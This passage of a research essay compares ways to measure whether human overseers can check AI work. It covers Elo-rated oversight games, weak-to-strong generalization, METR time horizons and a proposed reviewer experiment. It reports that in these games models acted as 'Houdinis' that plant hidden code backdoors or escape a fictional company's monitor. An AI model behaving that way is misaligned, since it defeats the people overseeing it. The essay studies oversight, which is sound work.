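When the ratings are equal, the fraction is 50%. When the Houdini is 400 points ahead, it is 1/(1 + 10), or 9%. This is the Rasch formula in different units, with the Guard's rating as the ability and the Houdini's as the difficulty. One logit equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. The laundry study's estimate of 1.5 logits per order was uncertain even for laundry, but if it applied here, one order would equal about 260 points.

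Each model gets one rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. To predict results for models that haven't played, the researchers relate these ratings to general ability. Their curve has three parts:

- Below some minimum ability g₁, the model can't really play, and its game rating stays flat.
- Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general ability adds α points to the game rating.
- Above g₂, more ability makes no difference.

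They tested the curve on a game in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and the first to reach 21 wins. A player who brings the count to 1, 6, 11 or 16 can force a win. Weak models wrote programs that played badly, and better models wrote better ones until they found this strategy, after which the programs could not play any better.

The paper then covers four games that resemble oversight. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

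| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | How the Guard wins | Success at 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Eliminate the other players without revealing itself | Five villagers find it and vote it out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argue a judge into the wrong answer | The judge picks the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a program that still passes its tests | The fault doesn't work, or the Guard flags it | 10.0% |
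| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | The company's monitor prevents the escape | 9.4% |

These percentages assume nested oversight rather than a single contest. A trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still, with whatever number of steps works best. Each step is easier than supervising the strongest model directly, but every step has to succeed.

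One of the paper's examples shows the trade-off. The target is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability and 300 points above it in the game, and each point of general ability adds one point in the game. With a single step, the Guard wins 15% of the time. With one model added halfway between, the Guard is 50 points behind in the game at each step and wins 43% of the time, so both steps succeed 18% of the time. Adding a third step lowers the chance that every step succeeds to 16%.

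Debate has by far the highest result, at 51.7%, but a judge who tosses a coin would get 50%. Random players almost never win the other games.

The figure for Backdoor Code has a different problem. In the games played, even the strongest Houdinis won barely more than half the time against the weakest Guards, so the estimate of 10% for the Guard seems to come from extending the fitted lines well beyond those games. The lines are also hard to interpret, because the Guard wins whenever the Houdini's fault fails to work, whether or not the Guard noticed anything. Smarter Houdinis won more often because more of their faults worked, but they were no better at hiding the faults that did. The Guards' falling success rate therefore mostly reflects better programming by the Houdinis, and is weak evidence about whether deception was getting harder to detect.

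Every player was a language model that the researchers had told to attack or defend. They measured general ability by each model's score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, and they acknowledge that these votes may partly reward pleasing answers. A human overseer would have to play the same games to be placed on the same scale. The researchers ran 50 wargames for each pair of models. Fifty code reviews at ten minutes each would take an engineer more than eight hours, and if the engineer won five of them, the true success rate could still be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. The rating would also apply only to code review against the one model the engineer faced.

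Still, once researchers have fitted the curve, they can estimate the odds for a new model from its general ability alone, which they can't do with sandwiching. A complexity score may therefore not be the only way to predict failures in advance.

### How much of the gap training recovers

*A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) counts weak-to-strong training among the methods that researchers have assessed by sandwiching, although no people take part. A small model stands in for the human supervisor and a large one for the more capable AI. The small model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and the researchers train the large model on those labels to see whether it merely copies the small model or does better.

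Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the test in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with this score:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is the large model trained on labels from the small model, the supervisor, and the ceiling is the same large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 60% of the gap.

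In the original experiments, students consistently outperformed their supervisors. A GPT-4 student with a supervisor at the level of the much older and smaller GPT-2 came close to GPT-3.5 on language tasks. This required changing the training so that the student could keep its own confident answers when the supervisor's labels disagreed. Ordinary training recovered less of the gap, and far less when the student was trained as a reward model.

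Much of the recent work is about why weak-to-strong generalization happens. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) attributes it to what the student learned beforehand, and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes it as drawing out features from the student's latent knowledge. If the papers are right, the score depends heavily on what the student already knew, so a high score for one student wouldn't transfer to another with the same supervisor and task.

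The score also doesn't measure how many mistakes remain. A supervisor at 90%, a student at 96% and a ceiling of 100% also give a score of 60%, but this student makes 4 mistakes per hundred answers, compared with 28 for the earlier student. The score is unstable when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 62%, a change of one percentage point in the student's result moves the score by 50 points.

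The bigger limitation for an employer is that the score measures the student's performance, when the employer needs to know whether the supervisor can tell good work from bad. A model trained on a person's flawed judgements could perform excellently without making that person any better at noticing its remaining errors. The formula also requires correct labels for both the test and the ceiling, so researchers can calculate the score only for tasks where somebody already knows the answers.

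### The length of task an AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR pays professionals to attempt each task, averages the times of those who succeed, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve of the model's success against human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

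Measured time horizons have risen fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), uses longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

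Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had explained in January that few tasks remained that the newest models couldn't do, and that it is hard to find a model's limit with tasks it nearly always completes. By May, METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The November suite has longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a test.

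The human times are a further source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data without treating each time as exact. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised horizons by 28 to 47%. In March, METR (2026) had examined noise in the human times and found a bias in the other direction. Correcting for it might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, though the right correction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

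Making a task ten times longer doesn't always make it harder by the same amount, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a constant increase. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

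METR tries to keep the sheer volume of work out of its measure. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because different people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Discounting parallel work excludes the most obvious kind of horizontal complexity, in which the parts are unrelated, but it doesn't exclude a long chain of simple steps that depend on one another.

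Task length also leaves a lot of difficulty unexplained. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length separated the tasks it could do from the ones it couldn't. The difference might be the number of layers, but it could just as easily be an unfamiliar programming library.

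For oversight, the main weakness of METR's original tasks is that nearly all of them have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, so they are the tasks that least need a human overseer. AI performance dropped substantially when METR scored the work as a whole instead of with automatic tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

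*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, which Faisal reports as 16 and 9 minutes. The tasks aren't directly comparable, because staff may ask for impossible things, an objection Naam addresses, whereas METR's tasks were designed to be doable. But an overseer at one of these companies reviews the kind of tasks staff request, so a horizon from the benchmark would make the AI's work seem far more dependable than it is.

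A time horizon measures how long a person would take to do the work and doesn't involve an overseer. Checking a week's work may take a minute or another week. At the horizon, half of the results are wrong. METR's automatic tests identify the wrong ones, but an overseer usually has to find them some other way.

### What an order could add

The table compares these measures with the complexity gap.

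| Measure | What researchers need | What they get | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwiching | Non-experts, a model, answers that experts can grade | How often supervised answers are right | Why supervision failed |
| Elo | Many games between overseer and AI | The overseer's chance of winning | Whether the overseer noticed anything |
| Performance gap recovered | Correct labels and three trained models | The share of lost ability that the student regains | How many errors remain, and who could spot them |
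| Time horizon | Human times and automatically scored AI results | The task length that gives 50% success | How hard the work is to check |
| Complexity gap | An analysis of the checking task and a test of the overseer | The distance between them in orders | Volume, knowledge, time pressure |

The first three measures need results from the overseer, the AI or their stand-ins on the kind of task in question. By contrast, an analyst can assign a task's order of complexity before anyone attempts it, and before the AI that will do it exists. But the complexity gap also depends on the overseer's stage, which must be tested. That test needn't involve the AI's work, so a company could test an overseer once and use the result for many reviews, if people's stages are stable within a field.

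Orders would probably be most useful for choosing experimental tasks. A team running a sandwiching study needs questions that its experts get right and its non-experts get wrong, and usually finds them by trial and error. Teams have tended to withhold a text or limit the time, because that reliably makes people do worse. With orders, a team could give people every fact and unlimited time, and make the reasoning harder instead. It could write one version of a database review at the formal order and another at the systematic order, with similar length and the same vocabulary, and see whether debate helps more with one than the other. The team couldn't use time or Elo to work out how to write those two versions.

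An order could also help explain why models succeed on some two-hour tasks and fail on others. This would be easy to test because METR has published its results and about 15% of its tasks. If that share holds for the 228 tasks in Fithian's analysis, about 34 of them are public. Two analysts could score their order without seeing the results, then test whether it predicts success among tasks of similar length. With so few tasks, the test would detect only a strong effect. It would also cover doing the tasks rather than checking them, but if order predicted nothing here, METR would have little reason to add it to a benchmark.

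In most practical uses, time estimates work better than complexity scores. An expert can quickly guess how long a job will take without learning a scoring system, and METR's newest suite relies mostly on such guesses. The guesses are rough, but an estimate that is off by a factor of two still separates an hour's work from a week's. Analysts who score tasks by order of complexity can disagree by two orders about an eight-step installation. A manager can also estimate how long a piece of work would take to check, which METR doesn't measure, and compare that with the hours the reviewer has. Reviewers seem to run out of time and attention before they reach the limits of their understanding, so this comparison would catch more of today's failures than a complexity gap would.

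Completion time is a poor measure of difficulty for people who would never succeed. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that one expert in five manages in an hour gets the same score as a task that all five manage in an hour. An overseer below the required stage is like the four experts who failed, and more hours wouldn't help. A task's order is meant to capture this difference, but recording how many people failed is easier. Where people have already attempted similar tasks, their failure rate is better evidence than an order. An order is more useful only for tasks that nobody has tried, or that are too long or expensive to give to enough people.

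For those tasks, the alternative is to ask an experienced reviewer how hard the work would be to check and who could check it. The reviewer can consider misleading names, missing documentation and a colleague's weaknesses, which an order leaves out. Zhou and colleagues' raters needed only about a minute per question for each scale. But such ratings can be unreliable too, as the experts' disagreements in *TASTE* showed. Experts may also underestimate how hard a problem is for someone who can't yet see its structure. No published study seems to have compared expert ratings with orders on the same checking tasks, so the claim that orders would do better is untested.

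## How to compute the gap and test what it predicts

A complexity score can compete with an experienced reviewer's guess only if it gives predictions that could turn out wrong. We can use the complexity gap to predict the chance that a particular overseer finds the fault in a particular piece of work. The numbers in the worked example illustrate the method and are not a forecast.

### From two scores to a prediction

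The calculation has five steps.

1. Write down the exact question the overseer has to answer, and find the simplest route that reliably answers it.
2. Score the order of that route, which is the order of the checking task.
3. Test the overseer on separate tasks from the same field, and find the order at which they succeed half the time.
4. Subtract the overseer's score from the task's score.
5. Convert the gap into a chance of success, using an estimate of how much harder tasks get with each order.

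If s is the number of logits per order, the last step is the Rasch formula with the gap in it:

P = 1/(1 + exp(s × gap))

The laundry study's average of about 1.5 logits per order can serve as s. On Commons and colleagues' published item map, the five orders from primary to systematic have average difficulties of roughly −3.6, −2.0, −0.4, 1.25 and 2.6. The first three steps are therefore about 1.6 logits each, and the last is 1.35.

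Suppose an engineer gets half of formal database reviews right, so their score is 10. The table applies the formula to the three changes to the online shop.

| Change to check | Order | Gap | Chance of finding the fault | Right verdicts if the engineer otherwise tosses a coin | Faults missed if the engineer otherwise approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an index | 10 | 0 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
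| Removing the lock | 11 | +1 | 18% | 59% | 82% |
| Separate stock counts for each region | 12 | +2 | 5% | 52% | 95% |

The last two columns depend on what the engineer does after finding nothing. An engineer who tosses a coin misses 41% of the faults in the second row, and one who approves by default misses 82%. If half the changes are faulty, both get 59% of their verdicts right. If only one change in twenty is faulty, the engineer who approves by default is right 96% of the time but still misses 82% of the faults. Accuracy is therefore a bad measure of oversight, and researchers should count missed faults and false alarms separately.

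Real reviewers seem closer to approving by default. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

Given the scoring error of ±0.34 of an order worked out earlier, the 18% in the second row could be anywhere from 12% to 27%. Using only the 1.35-logit step from formal to systematic gives 21%. The 5% in the third row is less certain because the laundry test had no metasystematic items, so we have to assume that the next step is as large as the others. The laundry items were also yes-or-no predictions, so their difficulties already include some lucky guesses, which the coin-toss column then counts again.

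A small complexity gap also doesn't mean that anyone is overseeing the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the oversight an AI research process needs minus the oversight it gets. An organisation with capable reviewers can still have a large oversight gap if it skips reviews to save money. The complexity gap measures only part of a reviewer's capacity to oversee.

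### Half the time, or just once?

The third step departs from the MHC, since Commons requires only one success at an order. The two rules can give very different answers.

If the same engineer does twenty systematic reviews, with an 18% chance of success on each, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.82^20, or 98%. For twenty metasystematic reviews, with a 5% chance on each, it is 64%. So the engineer will probably be placed at stage 12. The gap for removing the lock would then be −1, and the formula would predict an 82% chance of finding a fault that the engineer actually finds 18% of the time.

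The one-success rule fails when reviewers can only accept or reject, because someone who decides five metasystematic reviews by coin toss has a 97% chance of getting at least one right.

A 50% threshold avoids this and fits the Rasch model. But it isn't a safe standard for assigning work, because an overseer with a gap of zero misses up to half the faults. A company could keep the 50% point as the unit of measurement and require a negative gap. METR's measurements of AI models have the same problem. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reproduces the curve for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which shows both the 50% and the 80% point.

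At 1.5 logits per order, 80% success requires a task about 0.9 of an order below the overseer's 50% point, and 95% success requires one about two orders below. By this calculation, a company would need an engineer whose 50% point is at order 13, the same order as Maxwell, to catch 95% of the faults caused by removing a lock. That can't be right, because plenty of ordinary engineers spot missing locks reliably. Either people become much more consistent with practice than the laundry figures imply, or experienced engineers recognise the fault by a simpler route. Either way, a company would need to measure s on its own kind of work.

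### Designing the missing experiment

Employers and psychologists have long checked tests by comparing people's scores with a measure of their performance, called the criterion. The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) lists training grades and supervisor ratings among the usual criteria. Supervisor ratings wouldn't work here, because a supervisor who can't find the faults will rate a careless reviewer highly. The criterion has to be how well reviewers find faults that the researchers know are there.

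Database changes would be good material, since running the code usually shows whether it works. Each change would have a correct version and a subtly wrong one, and no overseer would see both. The changes would cover the formal, systematic and metasystematic orders, with short and long examples of each, so that order and length vary independently.

The metasystematic changes need some care because there is no known answer to which design a shop should prefer. There is, however, a known answer to whether a specific claim about two designs is true, such as the agent's earlier claim that the regional design takes every order during a connection failure and cancels none.

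The faults also have to be equally hard to spot at every order, which may be the hardest requirement to meet. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), people chose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content, with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. The odds of choosing correctly were about ten times higher when the AI's suggestion was clearly out of scope than when it was a near miss. That difference is 2.3 logits, which is larger than the laundry study's estimate for a whole order. If the formal faults were obvious and the systematic ones were near misses, the gap would seem to predict failure even if complexity made no difference.

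The same study found that changing the type of AI assistance raised accuracy on wrong suggestions by 28 percentage points, so every overseer should have the same tools. Error size matters too, since *EduPanel*'s experts caught 29% of the planted errors that were off by two points and 55% of those off by four.

Planted faults may not resemble the ones AI systems make. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI errors can differ from human errors and so be harder for reviewers to spot, partly because training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct. About half the faults should therefore come from real AI agents, and experts should confirm these afterwards by running the code.

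Two analysts would score each checking task without seeing the results or each other's scores. The analysts can only set an upper limit on a task's order, so a few pilot reviewers should explain how they reached their verdicts. If several of them found a simpler method than the analysts assumed, the task gets that method's order. The researchers would publish all the scores before the main experiment starts.

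Other analysts would score the overseers, using database problems that involve no AI output. If the test used the same kind of review as the experiment, it might only show that people who miss faults in one review also miss them in another. The problems should come in random order, and unanswered ones shouldn't count as wrong.

Even a long test estimates a person's position only roughly. Suppose an engineer whose true position is 10.5 attempts forty problems, ten at each order from abstract to metasystematic. At 1.5 logits per order, the estimate would have a margin of error of about ±0.5 of an order. Errors of this size make the gap look like a weaker predictor than it is, so the analysis has to correct for them.

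In the main experiment, each overseer would review twelve changes: a short and a long one at each order, each in a correct and a faulty form. They would accept or reject each change and say what was wrong with any they rejected. Asking for the fault removes nearly all lucky guesses. Researchers should record any doubts as well as the decision, because the experts in *EduPanel* often disagreed with a planted error without acting on it. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

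Half of the overseers would get ten minutes per change and the other half twenty. If the MHC is right, extra time should help with long changes at or below the overseer's stage but do little for short changes above it. None of the rival explanations predicts this as clearly.

### How many overseers and how many tasks

A small pilot with about 34 verdicts at each gap, each from a different person, would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of faults found from 50% at a gap of zero to 18% at a gap of one. If overseers could reject by guessing, the rates would be 75% and 59%, and the pilot would need about 135 verdicts at each gap.

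Showing that the predictions are the right size takes more data. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a formula that predicts which patients will get worse. One of their main measures is the calibration slope, which is 1 if differences between patients are as large as predicted, 0.5 if they are half as large, and 0 if the predictions are useless.

A common rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients who get worse and 100 who don't. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) show why a fixed number is unreliable. They simulated studies of 100 patients each, using a covid-19 formula that was correct by design. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100%. To measure the slope to within ±0.15, they needed 949 patients, of whom 408 would get worse. *External validation of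 clinical prediction models* simulated a different formula, and even with 200 cases the margin for the slope averaged about ±0.17.

Their target of ±0.15 can serve for overseers too. Suppose the gaps in the experiment are evenly divided between −1, 0 and +1, and L is the predicted log-odds of finding the fault, which is 1.5, 0 or −1.5. For a balanced design like this, the number of verdicts on faulty changes is

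n = 1/(SE² × average of L²P(1 − P))

where SE is the standard error of the slope. A margin of ±0.15 means an SE of 0.15/1.96, or 0.0765. The average is 0.224, so n is about 760.

Verdicts from the same person tend to resemble each other, so the experiment needs more of them. If each overseer judges six faulty changes and the correlation between one person's verdicts is 0.1, the total rises by half to about 1,140 verdicts, which takes 190 overseers. If the gaps ran only from −0.5 to +0.5, the experiment would need nearly three times as many overseers, so it should include some people for whom the work is clearly too hard and some who find it easy.

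Adding more overseers can't make up for having too few tasks. With only two faulty changes at each order, one oddly worded example could decide the result. If faults at the same order typically differ in difficulty by about a logit, twenty faulty changes per order would give a margin of ±0.3 logits on the estimate of s. Uncertainty from the verdicts widens that margin to about ±0.4.

These figures are rough, so before recruiting anyone, researchers should simulate the whole experiment with overseers and tasks that vary as real ones do. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) also covers studies that aim to detect a difference from a chosen target instead of reaching a given margin.

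Researchers would need one round of reviews to estimate s for database work and a second, with different overseers and different changes, to test the formula. The numbers above are for the second round only, because the sample-size guidance is for testing a formula on new data.

### The rivals

The experiment should also measure simpler things that might predict missed faults just as well.

| Predictor | How to measure it | Why it might do better |
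|---|---|---|
| Task length | Time a skilled reviewer needs for the check | Overseers run out of time before they run out of understanding |
| Text length | Words and lines in the change and its explanation | Long material hides faults and can look thorough |
| Domain knowledge | A short factual test about databases | People find faults they have met before |
| Expert rating | A senior engineer's estimate of how likely this overseer is to find the fault | It can take everything else into account |

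Text length could affect verdicts both because longer text takes more time to read and because a long explanation might win approval for a faulty change. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of AI answers tended to treat density and the number of references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were credible. To separate the two effects, researchers could vary the length of the code and the length of the explanation independently.

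Expert ratings are the most serious rival, but they may predict some kinds of failure and miss others. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), annotators rated the difficulty of questions about the EU's AI Act, and AI systems then answered them. Rated difficulty correlated moderately with wrong answers, but not with errors in the references the systems gave. These were mistakes by AI systems, not by people checking them, so the result is only weak evidence of what a senior engineer's ratings might miss.

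Comparing the rivals with the gap requires a larger experiment. If the rivals account for half of the variation in the gap, the experiment needs about twice as many verdicts and tasks to reach the same precision, or 380 overseers and 120 changes, each in two versions. At an average of fifteen minutes per review, the reviews alone would take 1,140 hours. Writing 120 realistic changes with equally subtle faults might be harder than finding the engineers.

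### Which results would settle it

The gap combines two numbers, so the analysis should first enter them separately:

log-odds of finding the fault = a − b × order + c × stage + effects of the rivals

The proposal holds only if b and c are both positive and about equal. If c is positive but b is near zero, some people are better reviewers than others, but task order makes no difference. If b is positive but c is near zero, higher-order checks are harder for everyone, and a company gains nothing by assigning overseers by stage. Researchers who report only the gap could mistake either result for a success.

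If b and c are similar, their shared value is the number of logits per order. A reasonable dividing line is 0.75, half of the laundry estimate. At that value, one extra order lowers an overseer's chance of finding a fault from 50% to 32%, still enough to affect who should do a review. The proposal would pass if the whole margin of error lay above 0.75 and fail if it all lay below. If the margin included 0.75, the experiment was too small. With a margin of ±0.4, the experiment would give a clear answer more than nine times in ten if the true value were either 1.5 or zero.

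Some results would count against the proposal regardless of the average. *Theoretical Complexity vs. Rasch Item Difficulty in Reading Tests* reports that harder reading questions often test lower-order abilities. If overseers similarly missed more faults in long formal changes than in short systematic ones, a company that assigned reviews by order of complexity would give its best reviewers the wrong work. The proposal would also look weaker if extra time helped overseers as much with changes above their stage as with those below it, because distinguishing too much material from too many layers would then have no practical use.

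The shape of the decline also matters. Columbia Public Health's *Rasch Modeling* describes how to plot people's results against the smooth S-shaped curve that the Rasch model predicts. In the MHC, a person either completes a task or doesn't, which suggests a sudden drop just above the overseer's stage. A sudden drop would give a company a natural cutoff, whereas with a smooth curve it would have to decide how many missed faults to accept.

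The last test compares the gap with the expert ratings. Researchers would fit one model with all the rival predictors and another that adds the gap, then see which better predicts the verdicts on new changes. If the gap passes every other test but adds nothing to a senior engineer's estimate, the orders would still describe something real about checking. But a company could get the same information by asking the engineer, which takes a few minutes and requires no training in the MHC.
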